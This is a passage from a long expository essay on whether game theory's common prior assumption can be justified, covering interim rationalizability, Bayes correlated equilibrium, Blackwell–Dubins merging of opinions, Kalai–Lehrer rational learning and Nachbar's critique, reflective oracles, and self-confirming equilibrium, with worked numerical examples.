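Adding facts in this way works quite generally. Liu (2009) proved in *On redundant types and Bayesian formulation of incomplete information* that, under a mild condition, any model with redundant types is equivalent to a model without them over a larger set of facts. Liu concludes that redundant types change equilibrium predictions only because they reflect uncertainty that the players have and the analyst did not specify. An analyst who thinks her list of facts is complete should use a model without redundant types. Liu (2015) showed in *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information* that any partition model can be split uniquely into a model without redundant types and a correlating device that tells no player anything on her own. In Ely and Pęski's example,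 these are the one-type model and the pair of coins.

The ex ante stage also affects what Ann may conjecture about Bob. Under either form of interim rationalizability, low-cost Ann may expect low-cost Bob to choose A, while high-cost Ann expects that same type of Bob to choose B. Ann could not hold both expectations if she planned before learning her costs and used a single conjecture about how each type of Bob would act. Dekel and colleagues note that an ex ante version of the theory need not be stricter if it lets her conjecture vary with her own type. It may even be more permissive, because a type that a player's own prior ruled out need not act rationally.

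### A known prior and unknown signals

An action is interim correlated rationalizable for a type exactly when some type with the same hierarchy plays it in a Bayesian equilibrium of some model. Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2017) point out in *Characterizing the Strategic Impact of Misspecified Beliefs* that this makes interim correlated rationalizability the relevant concept for an analyst who does not know the players' true type space. The models need not have a common prior. In *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium and the Comparison of Information Structures in Games*, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris (2016) considered an analyst who does assume a common prior but does not know what signals the players receive.

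Imagine a mediator who knows the state and privately recommends an action to each player. Let p(θ, a) be the probability that the state is θ and the recommended actions are a, with the probabilities of the states fixed by the prior. If the players have no other information, p is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every pair of her actions aᵢ and bᵢ,

Σ p(θ, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

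where the sum runs over the states and the others' actions. This is the condition for a correlated equilibrium with the state added. If the analyst knows that the players have certain signals, the inequality must hold for each signal separately. Bergemann and Morris proved that these distributions are exactly the outcomes of Bayesian equilibria in which the players have the known signals and possibly others. The more information the players are known to have, the fewer outcomes are possible.

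In Ely and Pęski's game, the mediator can recommend matching letters in state +1 and different letters in state −1. The concept therefore includes the outcome that the coins make possible, even if the analyst doesn't know about the coins. In the betting game, however, the concept rules out betting. A player can always get 0 by not betting, so following the recommendations must give each player an expected payoff of at least 0. But the two payoffs sum to −2 if both players bet and −1 if only one does. Since both expectations are taken under the same distribution p, the probability of any bet must be zero.

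Without a mediator or a real draw of signals, p needs the same defence as the prior in Aumann's theorem about correlated equilibrium.

### Small changes at high levels

An analyst rarely knows more than the first few levels of anyone's beliefs. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) showed that predictions can depend heavily on the higher levels.

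One of their examples adapts Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game. Two allies each decide whether to attack. An ally who attacks gets θ if the other also attacks and θ − 1 if the other doesn't. An ally who doesn't attack gets 0. If it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4, either action is rationalizable. Attacking is worthwhile for an ally who believes there is at least a 0.6 probability that the other will attack.

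Now suppose that θ is equally likely to be −0.4 or 0.4, and only ally 1 observes it. If θ is 0.4, her computer sends ally 2 a message. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1/2 chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

If θ is −0.4, ally 1 does not attack, since attacking loses whatever ally 2 does. If ally 2 receives nothing, he assigns probability 2/3 to θ being −0.4, so he does not attack either. If ally 1 sends a message and hears nothing back, she assigns probability 2/3 to her message having been lost, in which case he will not attack. The probability that he attacks is at most 1/3, which is below 0.6, so she does not attack. The same reasoning applies to ally 2 when he has received one message, and to every later step. So neither ally attacks, however many messages get through. Yet an ally who has sent and received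 a hundred messages in total knows that θ is 0.4, knows that the other knows it, and so on through a hundred levels.

If the alternative value of θ is 1.2 instead of −0.4, ally 1 attacks when she observes it, because attacking is then better than not attacking whatever ally 2 does. By the same chain of reasoning, every type now attacks.

Weinstein and Yildiz studied games in which each action is strictly dominant for some possible payoffs. They proved that if an action is interim correlated rationalizable for a type in a finite model, then for any number n, another type has almost the same beliefs at the first n levels but has that action as its only rationalizable one.

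To see why, suppose an action is Ann's unique best reply to some forecast. We can replace each type of Bob in that forecast with a type who is certain of payoffs that make the action she expects from him dominant. Ann's beliefs about the payoffs have not changed, but this is now the only forecast of Bob's play she can hold, so only her best reply survives. Repeating the step with these new types moves the change to higher and higher levels of belief.

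Economists often use stricter theories to choose among rationalizable actions. Weinstein and Yildiz's result implies that if an analyst observes only finitely many levels of belief, any prediction that goes beyond rationalizability could be wrong even according to her own theory, because she can never exclude a nearby type for whom a different action is the only rationalizable one.

Later work limits this conclusion. Penta (2013) considers the condition on payoffs too demanding in many settings, because it essentially relaxes every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs. In *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, Heifetz and Kets (2018) find that some stricter predictions are robust if players' ability to reason may be limited. In *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, Wang (2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a similar theorem in games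 that unfold over time.

Chen and colleagues asked how accurate a model of the players' beliefs must be to predict their behaviour well in all games with payoffs within fixed bounds. They found that the model's errors must be small at every level of belief at once. A model that assumes common knowledge does not meet this standard for the allies, even after they have exchanged many messages, because their beliefs differ greatly from common knowledge at some high level.

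Chen and colleagues also reversed Lipman's finding that every type in the universal type space is close to types from models with a common prior. They showed that these common-prior types are nowhere dense if closeness requires similar behaviour. Behaviour can reveal the difference in a variant of the betting game where a player who bets alone loses 4 instead of 1. Dekel and colleagues report that betting in this variant is not rationalizable for any common-prior type, but is rationalizable for some other types, for example when each player is certain that the state is the one in which she wins.

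Whether an analyst should worry about the allies' messages also depends on the ex ante stage. In both variants, the prior probability that θ is 0.4 is only 1/2, whereas in the original game it is 1. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris, who compared models by their prior probabilities in 1997, would consider both variants far from the original. By their standard, some nearby model makes not attacking the only rationalizable action, but no nearby model makes attacking the only one. Weinstein and Yildiz compare interim beliefs instead, because they are concerned with players who never had an ex ante stage. If θ came from a draw with published odds, an analyst could use those odds to rule out the variants. Otherwise, the prior of 1/2 is only a way to describe what the allies believe now, so she cannot use it to dismiss a variant.

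## Whether shared experience makes priors agree

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz write in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* that economists most often justify assuming that priors differ little by arguing that enough common experience will eliminate disagreements. If this is right, economists can defend the common prior assumption without Aumann's claim that rational people must begin with the same prior, because experience will remove any initial differences.

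The argument works well for a coin. Suppose two people are estimating how often it lands heads, each starting from a beta distribution. Someone with the prior Beta(a, b) gives the next toss a probability a/(a + b) of landing heads. After seeing h heads and t tails, she gives it (a + h)/(a + b + h + t), as if she had started with a count of a heads and b tails. The first person's prior is Beta(1, 1), which treats every bias as equally likely, and the second's is Beta(10, 1), which strongly favours heads. Their probabilities of heads start at 0.50 and 0.91. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, they are 0.60 and 0.63, and after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, both are about 0.60.

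### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out a proof. Let P and Q be two people's probability distributions over endless sequences of observations. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event that has probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. After both people have seen the first n observations, let dₙ be their largest disagreement about any event A:

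dₙ = sup |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|.

If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ shrinks to zero with probability one according to Q. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, so that each person gives positive probability to every event the other does, both are certain in advance that their opinions will merge.

The proof tracks the ratio between the probabilities that Q and P gave to the observations so far. This ratio converges to a limit, which is positive with probability one under Q. Once the ratio has nearly stopped changing, the two people must be giving nearly the same probabilities to the next observations, since any substantial difference would change it again. In the coin example, the first person's prior gave the 100 tosses about eight times the probability that the second person's did. If the coin keeps landing heads 60% of the time, that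 ratio approaches ten, so the two people never agree about how likely the past tosses were, even though they come to agree about future ones.

People also come to agree about the next toss much sooner than they agree about everything. QuantEcon simulates 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, watched by people with the priors Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1). At the end, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are about 0.635 and 0.647. But dₙ is still 0.23, because they disagree about whether the long-run frequency of heads lies above a certain value. dₙ shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses.

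Absolute continuity is a demanding condition because it applies to infinite sequences. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads half the time, and another is certain that it does so 70% of the time. Both give positive probability to every finite run of tosses, so they never see a result that either thought impossible. But they disagree about which long-run frequencies are possible, and neither will ever change her forecast. The simulated coin also fails the condition, because both beta priors give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. We therefore need a different theorem to explain why opinions merge there. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that in many cases people can come to agree about the near future without absolute continuity.

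Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe absolute continuity as agreement on what events are possible, which is already a lot to agree on. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) explain in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that no prior can include every possible truth, even in theory. A standard Bayesian who left a hypothesis out of her prior must give it probability zero forever, even if somebody later proposes it and the evidence favours it. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that failure to merge is the general case, and calls for using evidence about human behaviour, ideally from experiments, to justify restrictions on beliefs.

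### Disagreement that survives the evidence

Merging concerns events that both people will go on observing, but players often care about a hidden fact and see only signals of it. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies people who see infinitely many such signals. If they know how probable each signal is given the hidden fact, standard results imply that their beliefs about the fact will eventually merge. The paper shows that in any such model, vanishingly small uncertainty about these probabilities can leave substantial, permanent disagreement.

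For example, Ann and Bob read the same customer reviews to find out whether a flour supplier is reliable. Both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is. Ann thinks 70% of reviews are positive if the supplier is reliable and 30% if it isn't, while Bob thinks the figures are 71% and 29%. If both were sure of their figures, they would soon agree. But each also thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reviews have nothing to do with reliability, in which case any share of positive reviews from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

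Suppose 70% of the reviews are positive. After 10,000 reviews, Ann and Bob are both almost certain that the supplier is reliable. By 100,000 reviews, Bob can tell that the share is not 71%. He concludes that the reviews have nothing to do with reliability, and his probability that the supplier is reliable returns to 1/2. Ann remains almost certain. They now make the same forecast about the next review but will disagree about the supplier forever. A smaller initial doubt would only delay this. If Ann knew Bob's opinions, she could have predicted the outcome from the start, because she was 99.9% sure that the share would be 70% or 30%, and either figure leaves Bob at 1/2.

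Acemoglu and his coauthors also worked out when a little uncertainty has this effect. Ann and Bob could settle their dispute if they learned which of many suppliers had been reliable and compared this with the reviews, but they can't if there is only one supplier and they never learn whether it was reliable.

### When each person learns alone

Blackwell and Dubins assumed that both people see the same data. In most games, each player also has evidence that the others have not seen. Even if everyone learns the truth, it may not become common knowledge. In 2008, Martin Cripps, Jeffrey Ely, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson asked when it does.

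Shared experience sometimes makes priors nearly agree. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, Ann and Bob consider these equally likely, and each tosses it 400 times in private. If the true figure is 60%, there is a 99% chance that both see at least 215 heads. Anyone who sees that many is almost certain that the figure is 60%, and so is more than 99% sure that the other person also saw at least 215. So whenever both have seen that many, each is more than 99% sure that both have, more than 99% sure that the other is this sure, and so on at every level.

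Private learning can also fail to produce this result. Each e-mail between the two allies moved their doubt up one level of reasoning about what the other knew, but did not reduce it.

### Learning to predict other players

In a game, the most important evidence is often how the other players behave. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) applies merging to infinitely repeated games. Each player knows her own payoffs, has a prior over her opponents' strategies for the whole repeated game, and maximises her expected payoff. The priors may differ, and she need not know her opponents' payoffs. If the actual course of play is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs, everyone eventually predicts future play accurately. They then play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, although they may still be wrong about what would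 happen after moves that nobody makes.

The condition holds if each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others really use, which game theorists call a grain of truth. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, recount Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player expects the other to cooperate until some chosen round, or until someone else defects, and then to defect for good. She gives positive probability to every choice of round, including never. Her best reply is to defect just before she thinks the other is likely to, or never to defect first. That is a strategy of the same kind, so the other player gave it positive probability. Once somebody defects, both correctly expect defection from then on.

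### The conflict between prediction and optimisation

This example works because best replies to the strategies in the set also belong to the set. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this condition is hard to meet when the set is varied. In many repeated games, if players optimise against sufficiently diverse beliefs, each chooses a strategy that the other had ruled out.

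In an example from Nachbar's 1996 draft, a woman and a man repeatedly play matching pennies, and she wins a round if the coins match. Each gives positive probability to three strategies the other might use: always playing heads, always playing tails, and tossing a fair coin every round. If the other player did use one of these, each would learn to predict it. But none of the three strategies is a best reply to these beliefs, because none responds to what the other player does. A best reply for her is to copy his first choice in every later round, and one for him is to play the opposite of her first choice in every later round.

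Suppose both start with heads. From the second round on, she always plays heads and he always plays tails, so she loses every time. After seeing him play heads and then tails, she rules out both constant strategies. This makes her certain that he is tossing a fair coin, so no run of tails, however long, will change her mind.

Adding more strategies to the set does not help. For any strategy without randomisation that she might choose in this game, he has a strategy that beats it in every round. If hers is a best reply to her beliefs, she must be so sure he won't use the winning strategy that she could not learn to predict it if he did. But if the set does not favour either player or any particular action, it will contain such a strategy for him. Nachbar proved that this conflict arises in games where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, provided the players care little enough about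 the future. In matching pennies and some other games, it arises however patient they are. Nachbar (2003) generalised the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*.

Allowing every possible strategy fails for another reason. Whatever rule a player uses to forecast her opponent's next action, some strategy always takes the action to which the rule assigns the lower probability. So no prior lets her learn to predict every strategy.

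The beta priors from the coin example lead to the same trouble when players use them to predict each other. Nachbar points out that a player who forecasts from past frequencies, as in fictitious play, acts like an impatient Bayesian with a beta prior. She treats her opponent as a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. If he is learning in the same way, she is wrong, because his choices depend on what she has done. In matching pennies, each player comes to believe that the other is choosing evenly at random, although typically neither is randomising.

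Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues in reply that Nachbar's requirement is too strong. A player needs to predict only the play that results when everyone optimises, not every strategy in a varied set. Suppose two people who walk the same path every morning want to keep to opposite sides, and each treats the other's choice of side as the toss of a biased coin. After they have avoided each other a few times, each grows more confident and keeps to the same side, so each does behave like a coin with a fixed bias. Norman shows that suitable beliefs allow learning in many coordination games like this one, though not in matching pennies.

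The beliefs still have to be suitable. With the three strategies in Nachbar's example, players who want to coordinate can also never manage to. Nachbar concludes that if a theory of learning needs special beliefs, the players must already be partly in equilibrium before they start to play. Norman notes that some other positive results assume common priors about payoffs, which a defender of the CPA can't take for granted.

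### Priors that include each other

Computer scientists have found a way around Nachbar's theorem by letting each player's prior include the others' reasoning. If Ann's program predicts Bob's by simulating it, and Bob's does the same with Ann's, neither ever finishes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, avoided this loop with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will choose a given action with a probability above p. The answer is correct if the probability is above or below p, and may be random if it is exactly p.

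The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to play heads, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. A definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program plays heads half the time, and the answers are consistent.

A prior can give positive probability to every program that chooses actions and can consult the oracle. One program of this kind can compute the prior's forecasts, and another can compute a best reply to the prior, using the oracle to compare actions and break ties. Each player's best reply is therefore a strategy to which the others gave positive probability from the start. The set of strategies is also large, since it includes every strategy that an ordinary computer can carry out. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper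 did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one, and show that Bayesian players with such priors eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually randomise almost evenly.

If the players don't know the game either, ordinary Bayesian optimisation may fail, because a player can decide that exploring is too dangerous and never discover her mistake. Both papers therefore also study Thompson sampling. A player who uses it picks one hypothesis about her surroundings at random, in proportion to its current probability. For a while she does what would be best if that hypothesis were true, and then she picks again. If everyone does this, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best reply approaches one.

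Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the oracle's set of strategies. The theorem assumes that for every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a non-randomising strategy that always picks an action the randomising one might have picked. The oracle's set violates this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do. Every program that never randomises is on the list, so this strategy is certain to differ from each of them in some round.

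However, the players must all use the same oracle, and different reflective oracles can give different answers, for example about programs that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify assuming a shared oracle, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. The players no longer need the same prior over strategies, but before play begins they still need a shared way to settle questions about mutual prediction.

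### One draw or many

Merging can give the bakers something very close to a common prior if their situation repeats. Suppose the flour merchant holds a new draw for cheap contracts every spring and publishes both bakers' costs at the end of each year. Ann and Bob may start with different opinions about the draw. As long as neither rules out what the other expects, they will eventually make nearly the same forecast for the next spring's draw. Just before that draw, they will be at a real ex ante stage and hold almost the same probabilities.

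Even then, they may disagree after learning something rare. Suppose their probabilities for any event now differ by at most 0.001, and both give probability 0.002 to a flood at the mill. Ann may be certain that a flood would raise Bob's costs, while Bob thinks it would do so only half the time. Their probabilities for a flood that raises his costs are then 0.002 and 0.001, which is within the limit. But if they learn that the mill has flooded, Ann will give probability 1 to a rise in Bob's costs and Bob will give it 1/2.

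In the town without a draw, Ann inherited one bakery with one level of costs. She and Bob could watch flour prices together for decades and come to agree about future prices, but those observations need not bring them closer on the prior probability that her costs were low. Next year's events could not confirm or correct the table's 0.6. Bob could place Ann in a group, such as all the bakers in the county, and count how many have low costs. He could also count only those who inherited their shops, or only those who buy from the same merchant, and get a different figure each time. To agree on a prior for Ann, they would first have to agree on which group to place her in, and they cannot determine that by counting.

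## Self-confirming equilibrium: stable play without a common prior

Players can settle into a stable pattern of play even if experience never brings their beliefs together. What people do determines what they see, so a false belief can last if it keeps its holder away from the evidence against it. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) built a solution concept on this fact in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given her beliefs, and her beliefs are correct about the path of play, which is the moves players actually make. She may be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires her to be right about those situations too.

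Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, give a simplified example from American monetary policy. The Federal Reserve chooses high or low inflation, and consumers respond with high or low unemployment. The Fed gets 2 for low unemployment and 1 for low inflation. Consumers would respond to either policy with low unemployment, but officials believe that low inflation would bring high unemployment. They therefore expect 2 from high inflation and 1 from low inflation. They choose high inflation, get the 2 they expected, and never discover that low inflation would have brought 3.

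High inflation is also the outcome of a Nash equilibrium in which consumers really would respond to low inflation with high unemployment. This plan doesn't lower their payoff, because they never have to carry it out. Similarly, in any game with one player in each of two roles, we can replace each player's untested plans with whatever her opponent believes them to be and get a Nash equilibrium with the same outcome. With three players, however, two of them may hold different beliefs about the third, and no single plan can match both.

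### The horse-shaped game

Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps used a three-player game to show this. Game theorists call it the horse game, after the shape of its tree. Player 1 goes across or down. If she goes across, player 2 also chooses between across and down. If both go across, the game ends and everyone gets 1. If either goes down, player 3 chooses L or R without knowing which of them did so. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, give a version with these payoffs, listed in the order of the players:

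| | Player 3 plays L | Player 3 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes down | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 3, x |
| Player 1 goes across and player 2 goes down | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 3, y |

Suppose player 1 is certain that player 3 would play R, and player 2 is certain that player 3 would play L. Each expects 0 from going down and 1 from going across, so both go across. They predict each other's moves correctly and get the payoffs they expected. Player 3 never moves, so neither sees evidence about what she would do.

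This outcome cannot occur in a Nash equilibrium. Let q be the probability that player 3 would play L. If players 1 and 2 are both right about her, they use the same q. Player 1 gains by going down if 3q > 1, or q > 1/3. Player 2 gains by going down if 3(1 − q) > 1, or q < 2/3. Every value of q satisfies at least one of these conditions, so at least one of the two players would gain by going down.

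Players 1 and 2 disagree about what player 3 would do, but an ordinary bet on her move would be worth nothing to either of them, because both are certain that she will not move. A large bet would change their behaviour. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars, and player 2 will pay player 1 $2 if player 3 plays R and collect $2 from player 1 if player 3 plays L. Player 1 now expects $2 from going down, so she goes down, and either she or player 2 learns of their mistake.

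According to *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine showed in 2005 that the no-trade theorem holds in self-confirming equilibrium. Some of the people who make a purely speculative trade must lose, and they will notice their losses. Learning can therefore end speculation between people who did not start with a common prior, if the same people trade often enough to learn.

Knowing player 3's payoffs may also settle the disagreement. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) considers players who use such knowledge to predict moves they have never seen. Player 3 always gets 0 from L, and she gets x or y from R, depending on who went down. If x and y are both positive, she would play R, so player 2 should go down. If both are negative, she would play L, so player 1 should go down. But if one is positive and the other negative, her best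 choice depends on who she thinks went down. Players 1 and 2 can disagree about what she thinks, and so about her move, and both go across.

Experiments can also correct false beliefs. Either player could go down once to see what happens, and Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1993 that sufficiently patient players experiment enough to rule out outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. False beliefs about more remote situations last longer. Suppose each player experiments with probability 1/t when moving in round t. A player who moves in every round will experiment infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A player who moves only when somebody else experiments has a probability of 1/t² of both moving and experiments in round t. These probabilities have a finite sum, so she experiments only a finite number of times, which may be too few for anyone to learn what follows.

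### Learning about Nature

*Selfconfirming Equilibrium and Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2011) presents a horse game in which Nature replaces player 3. Its definition of Nash equilibrium requires players to have correct beliefs about Nature as well as about each other, so the outcome in which players 1 and 2 both go across is still not a Nash equilibrium. But Harsanyi also defined Nash equilibrium for players with different priors about Nature's move. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium under that definition, since players 1 and 2 are right about each other's strategies and disagree only about Nature.

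Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, criticised this use of Nash equilibrium. If we replace Nature with an indifferent player who behaves the same way, Nash equilibrium then requires the other players to agree about her behaviour, although they have no new evidence. They also study whether people could learn to play such an equilibrium. In each round of their model, Nature draws everyone's type from a fixed distribution p, which the players do not know. Each player learns her own type, acts, and then receives a signal about what happened. The signal may reveal the others' actions, their types, her own payoff, or nothing.

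Let μᵢ be player i's belief about the distribution of types, and let σ̂ be what she thinks the others' strategies are, while σ is what they really are. In a self-confirming equilibrium, she plays a best reply to μᵢ and σ̂. For each of her types θᵢ, each action she takes and each signal she could then receive, it must also be true that

Σ μᵢ(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) × σ̂(a₋ᵢ | θ₋ᵢ) = Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) × σ(a₋ᵢ | θ₋ᵢ),

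where both sums run over the combinations of the others' types θ₋ᵢ and actions a₋ᵢ that would produce that signal. The left side is how often she expects the signal, and the right side is how often she receives it.

If the players observe everyone's types and actions, they all learn p, and the self-confirming equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria with a common prior. If they observe nothing, they can hold any beliefs, so the concept excludes almost nothing. When they observe actions but not types, a player's mistaken belief about the distribution of types can offset a mistaken belief about another player's strategy.

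In one of the paper's examples, Nature draws L or R with equal probability. An informed player sees the draw and gets 1 for naming it correctly, so she always does. Two uninformed players each choose between a safe action worth 3/4 and a gamble that yields 1 or nothing. The first uninformed player wins the gamble if the informed player names L, and the second wins if she names R. Suppose the first's prior gives L a probability of 0.9 and the second's gives it 0.1. In the Nash equilibrium with these priors, both know that the informed player names the draw correctly, so each expects 0.9 from gambling and chooses to gamble.

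If the two players saw the informed player's choices, they would learn that she names L half the time. Each gamble is therefore worth only 1/2, and both players would switch to the safe action. The first player could keep her prior of 0.9 only by revising her belief about the informed player's strategy. For instance, she might believe that the informed player never names L after R, and names L after only five ninths of the draws of L. She would then expect to see L named with probability 0.9 × 5/9 = 1/2, which matches what she sees. But her belief about the strategy would be wrong, so this would not be a Nash equilibrium either.

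The general problem is that Nash equilibrium with different priors requires people to learn everything about each other's strategies without learning the same things about Nature. A strategy links types to actions, and anyone with enough evidence to learn this link can usually also learn how often the types occur. When each player's payoff depends on the others' actions but not on their types, and everyone observes those actions, only the strategies of a Nash equilibrium with the correct prior can last.

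A player with correct beliefs about Nature can still choose wrongly. In another example, player 1's type is +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 otherwise. She chooses +1 or −1, and her payoff is her choice times her type, so she always matches her type. Player 2 also chooses +1 or −1, and his payoff is the product of both choices and her type. He should choose +1, which would always earn him 1. But suppose he observes only her choices, not his own payoffs. He may know the probabilities of her types and still think that she chooses +1 whenever her type is −1, and chooses at random when it is +1. He would then expect to see +1 in 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of the rounds, which matches what he observes. Under this theory −1 is his best choice, so he plays it and loses 1 every time.

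Different priors can sometimes last alongside correct beliefs about strategies. This can happen when players see each other's actions but not their own payoffs, agree about how often each type occurs, and disagree only about some further fact that nobody observes. These conditions are restrictive, since most people eventually find out whether they have made or lost money. Dekel and colleagues object to dropping the common prior assumption while keeping Nash equilibrium, but they are not arguing for the assumption itself and say that some situations may be better modelled without it. They allow that Nash equilibrium with different priors might be sensible if players reached it by deliberation, though they doubt that this could work when a game has several equilibria.

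### Caution and mistaken models

A player may also avoid an untried action because she does not know the odds. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, studied this attitude, called ambiguity aversion. In their example, a player can choose between two versions of matching pennies. One pays her 2 for a match and 1 otherwise, while the other pays 4 or 0. If she has played the first version for years against people who choose heads half the time, she knows that it pays 1.5 on average. Whatever single probability she gives to heads in the second version, one of her choices there has an expected payoff of at least 2, so a player who maximises her expected payoff would switch. A sufficiently ambiguity-averse player stays, because she has no evidence about how people play the second version, and either choice there might earn her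 nothing. The paper proves that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as ambiguity aversion increases.

Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo relaxed a different requirement in 2016. Their players consider only certain models of the world, all of which may be wrong. In what they call a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player acts on whichever of her models best fits the evidence her own behaviour produces. Suppose 60% of bakers undercut a new rival. One observer is certain that the figure is either 30% or 80%, and another that it is either 50% or 90%. After watching the same openings for many years, the first will be almost sure of 80% and the second of 50%. These two disagree about something they both observe, whereas in a self-confirming equilibrium people can disagree only about what they don't observe.

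### The prior as a frequency

In these learning models, repeated draws take the place of the ex ante stage. Suppose the flour merchant's yearly draw takes place in many towns, each with two bakeries, and always with the odds in the original table. Then 0.6 is the proportion of draws in which the first baker has low costs, whether or not anybody believed this figure at the start. As Dekel and colleagues remark, we need not treat Nature's move as an artificial construction when it happens repeatedly and players observe its consequences. This answers Gul's question about what the prior means, at least in such cases.

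The relevant frequency depends on how people meet. Suppose instead that each baker's costs are drawn once and never change, and that every year bakers move to new towns and face new rivals at random. As before, 60% of the bakers in Ann's role and 50% of those in Bob's have low costs, but random matching removes the correlation between rivals' costs. Ann now faces a low-cost Bob half the time whatever her own costs are, down from two thirds of the time when her costs were low. Both types of Ann would expect 0 from a second shop, whereas under the original table low-cost Ann expected −2 and high-cost Ann 3.

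Fixed types also limit what each person can learn. In an example from the same paper, staying out of a game gives a player 0. Going in gives a brave player 1 if her opponent plays L and 2 if he plays R, and gives a timid player 2 if he plays L and −1 if he plays R. The opponent always plays L. If types change from round to round, every player is sometimes brave, goes in, and learns from her payoff that the opponent plays L, so she also goes in when she is timid. If types are fixed, a timid player who expects R can stay out forever and never learn what the brave players know. There is then no reason why the beliefs of the two types should come from a single prior.

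If Nature makes one draw that applies to everyone in every round, the prior eventually stops mattering. Suppose Ann and Bob compete every week and their costs never change. Ann learns how Bob behaves with the costs he has, and the prior probability of his having different costs doesn't affect where their play settles. It affects only how likely each possible long-run outcome was before the draw.

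The frequency interpretation fits commuters choosing routes, who face much the same choice every weekday and learn by trial and error. It requires that conditions stay the same and that nobody tries to influence how others will play later. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) list these among the assumptions behind self-confirming equilibrium, along with priors weak enough for evidence to change them.

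An example from Fudenberg and Levine shows that when conditions change, people may have to reason beyond past frequencies. Until 2001, airlines trained crews to comply with hijackers, because most hijackings ended peacefully. In the paper's model, passengers lose 2 if they fight. If they comply, they lose 1 when the hijackers are mild and 3 when they are severe. Fighting is therefore better if the probability of severe hijackers is above 1/2, and decades of experience suggested that it was far lower. On September 11, passengers on United Flight 93 heard by telephone about the other planes and attacked their hijackers within half an hour. They had inferred that hijackings on the same morning were probably connected, whereas the past frequency of severe hijackers would have led them to comply.

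In a one-off encounter, such as a single negotiation between two governments, there may be no relevant frequency. Self-confirming equilibrium describes play after learning has ended, so it does not predict what people will do before they have had a chance to learn.

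## Designers, evolution and training as real earlier standpoints

Players who meet only once cannot learn the odds of their game by playing it, but something may have fixed their behaviour beforehand. A programmer may have written a machine's rule, natural selection may have shaped an animal's instincts, or training may have set a neural network's weights. These processes actually happen before the machine or animal has its private information, so they could supply the ex ante stage that the bakers lack. Whether they also supply a prior depends on what each process optimises and over which distribution of cases.

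### The programmer's beliefs

Suppose Ann buys a program to make her decisions, including whether to join the scheme in which the council predicts her policy, so that being willing to contribute 3 thousand when her costs are low earns her 4 thousand when they are high. The program will read her accounts before deciding, but the programmer writes its rule before anyone opens them. If the programmer gives low costs a probability of 0.5, a rule to contribute is worth 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 thousand, so she writes that rule. If she gives them a probability of 0.6, the rule is worth 4 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.2 thousand, so she writes a rule to refuse.

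The prior over Ann's type is now a probability that the programmer really held before learning the type. But the program reads the accounts as soon as it starts, and can follow its rule without ever computing a probability for what they contain.

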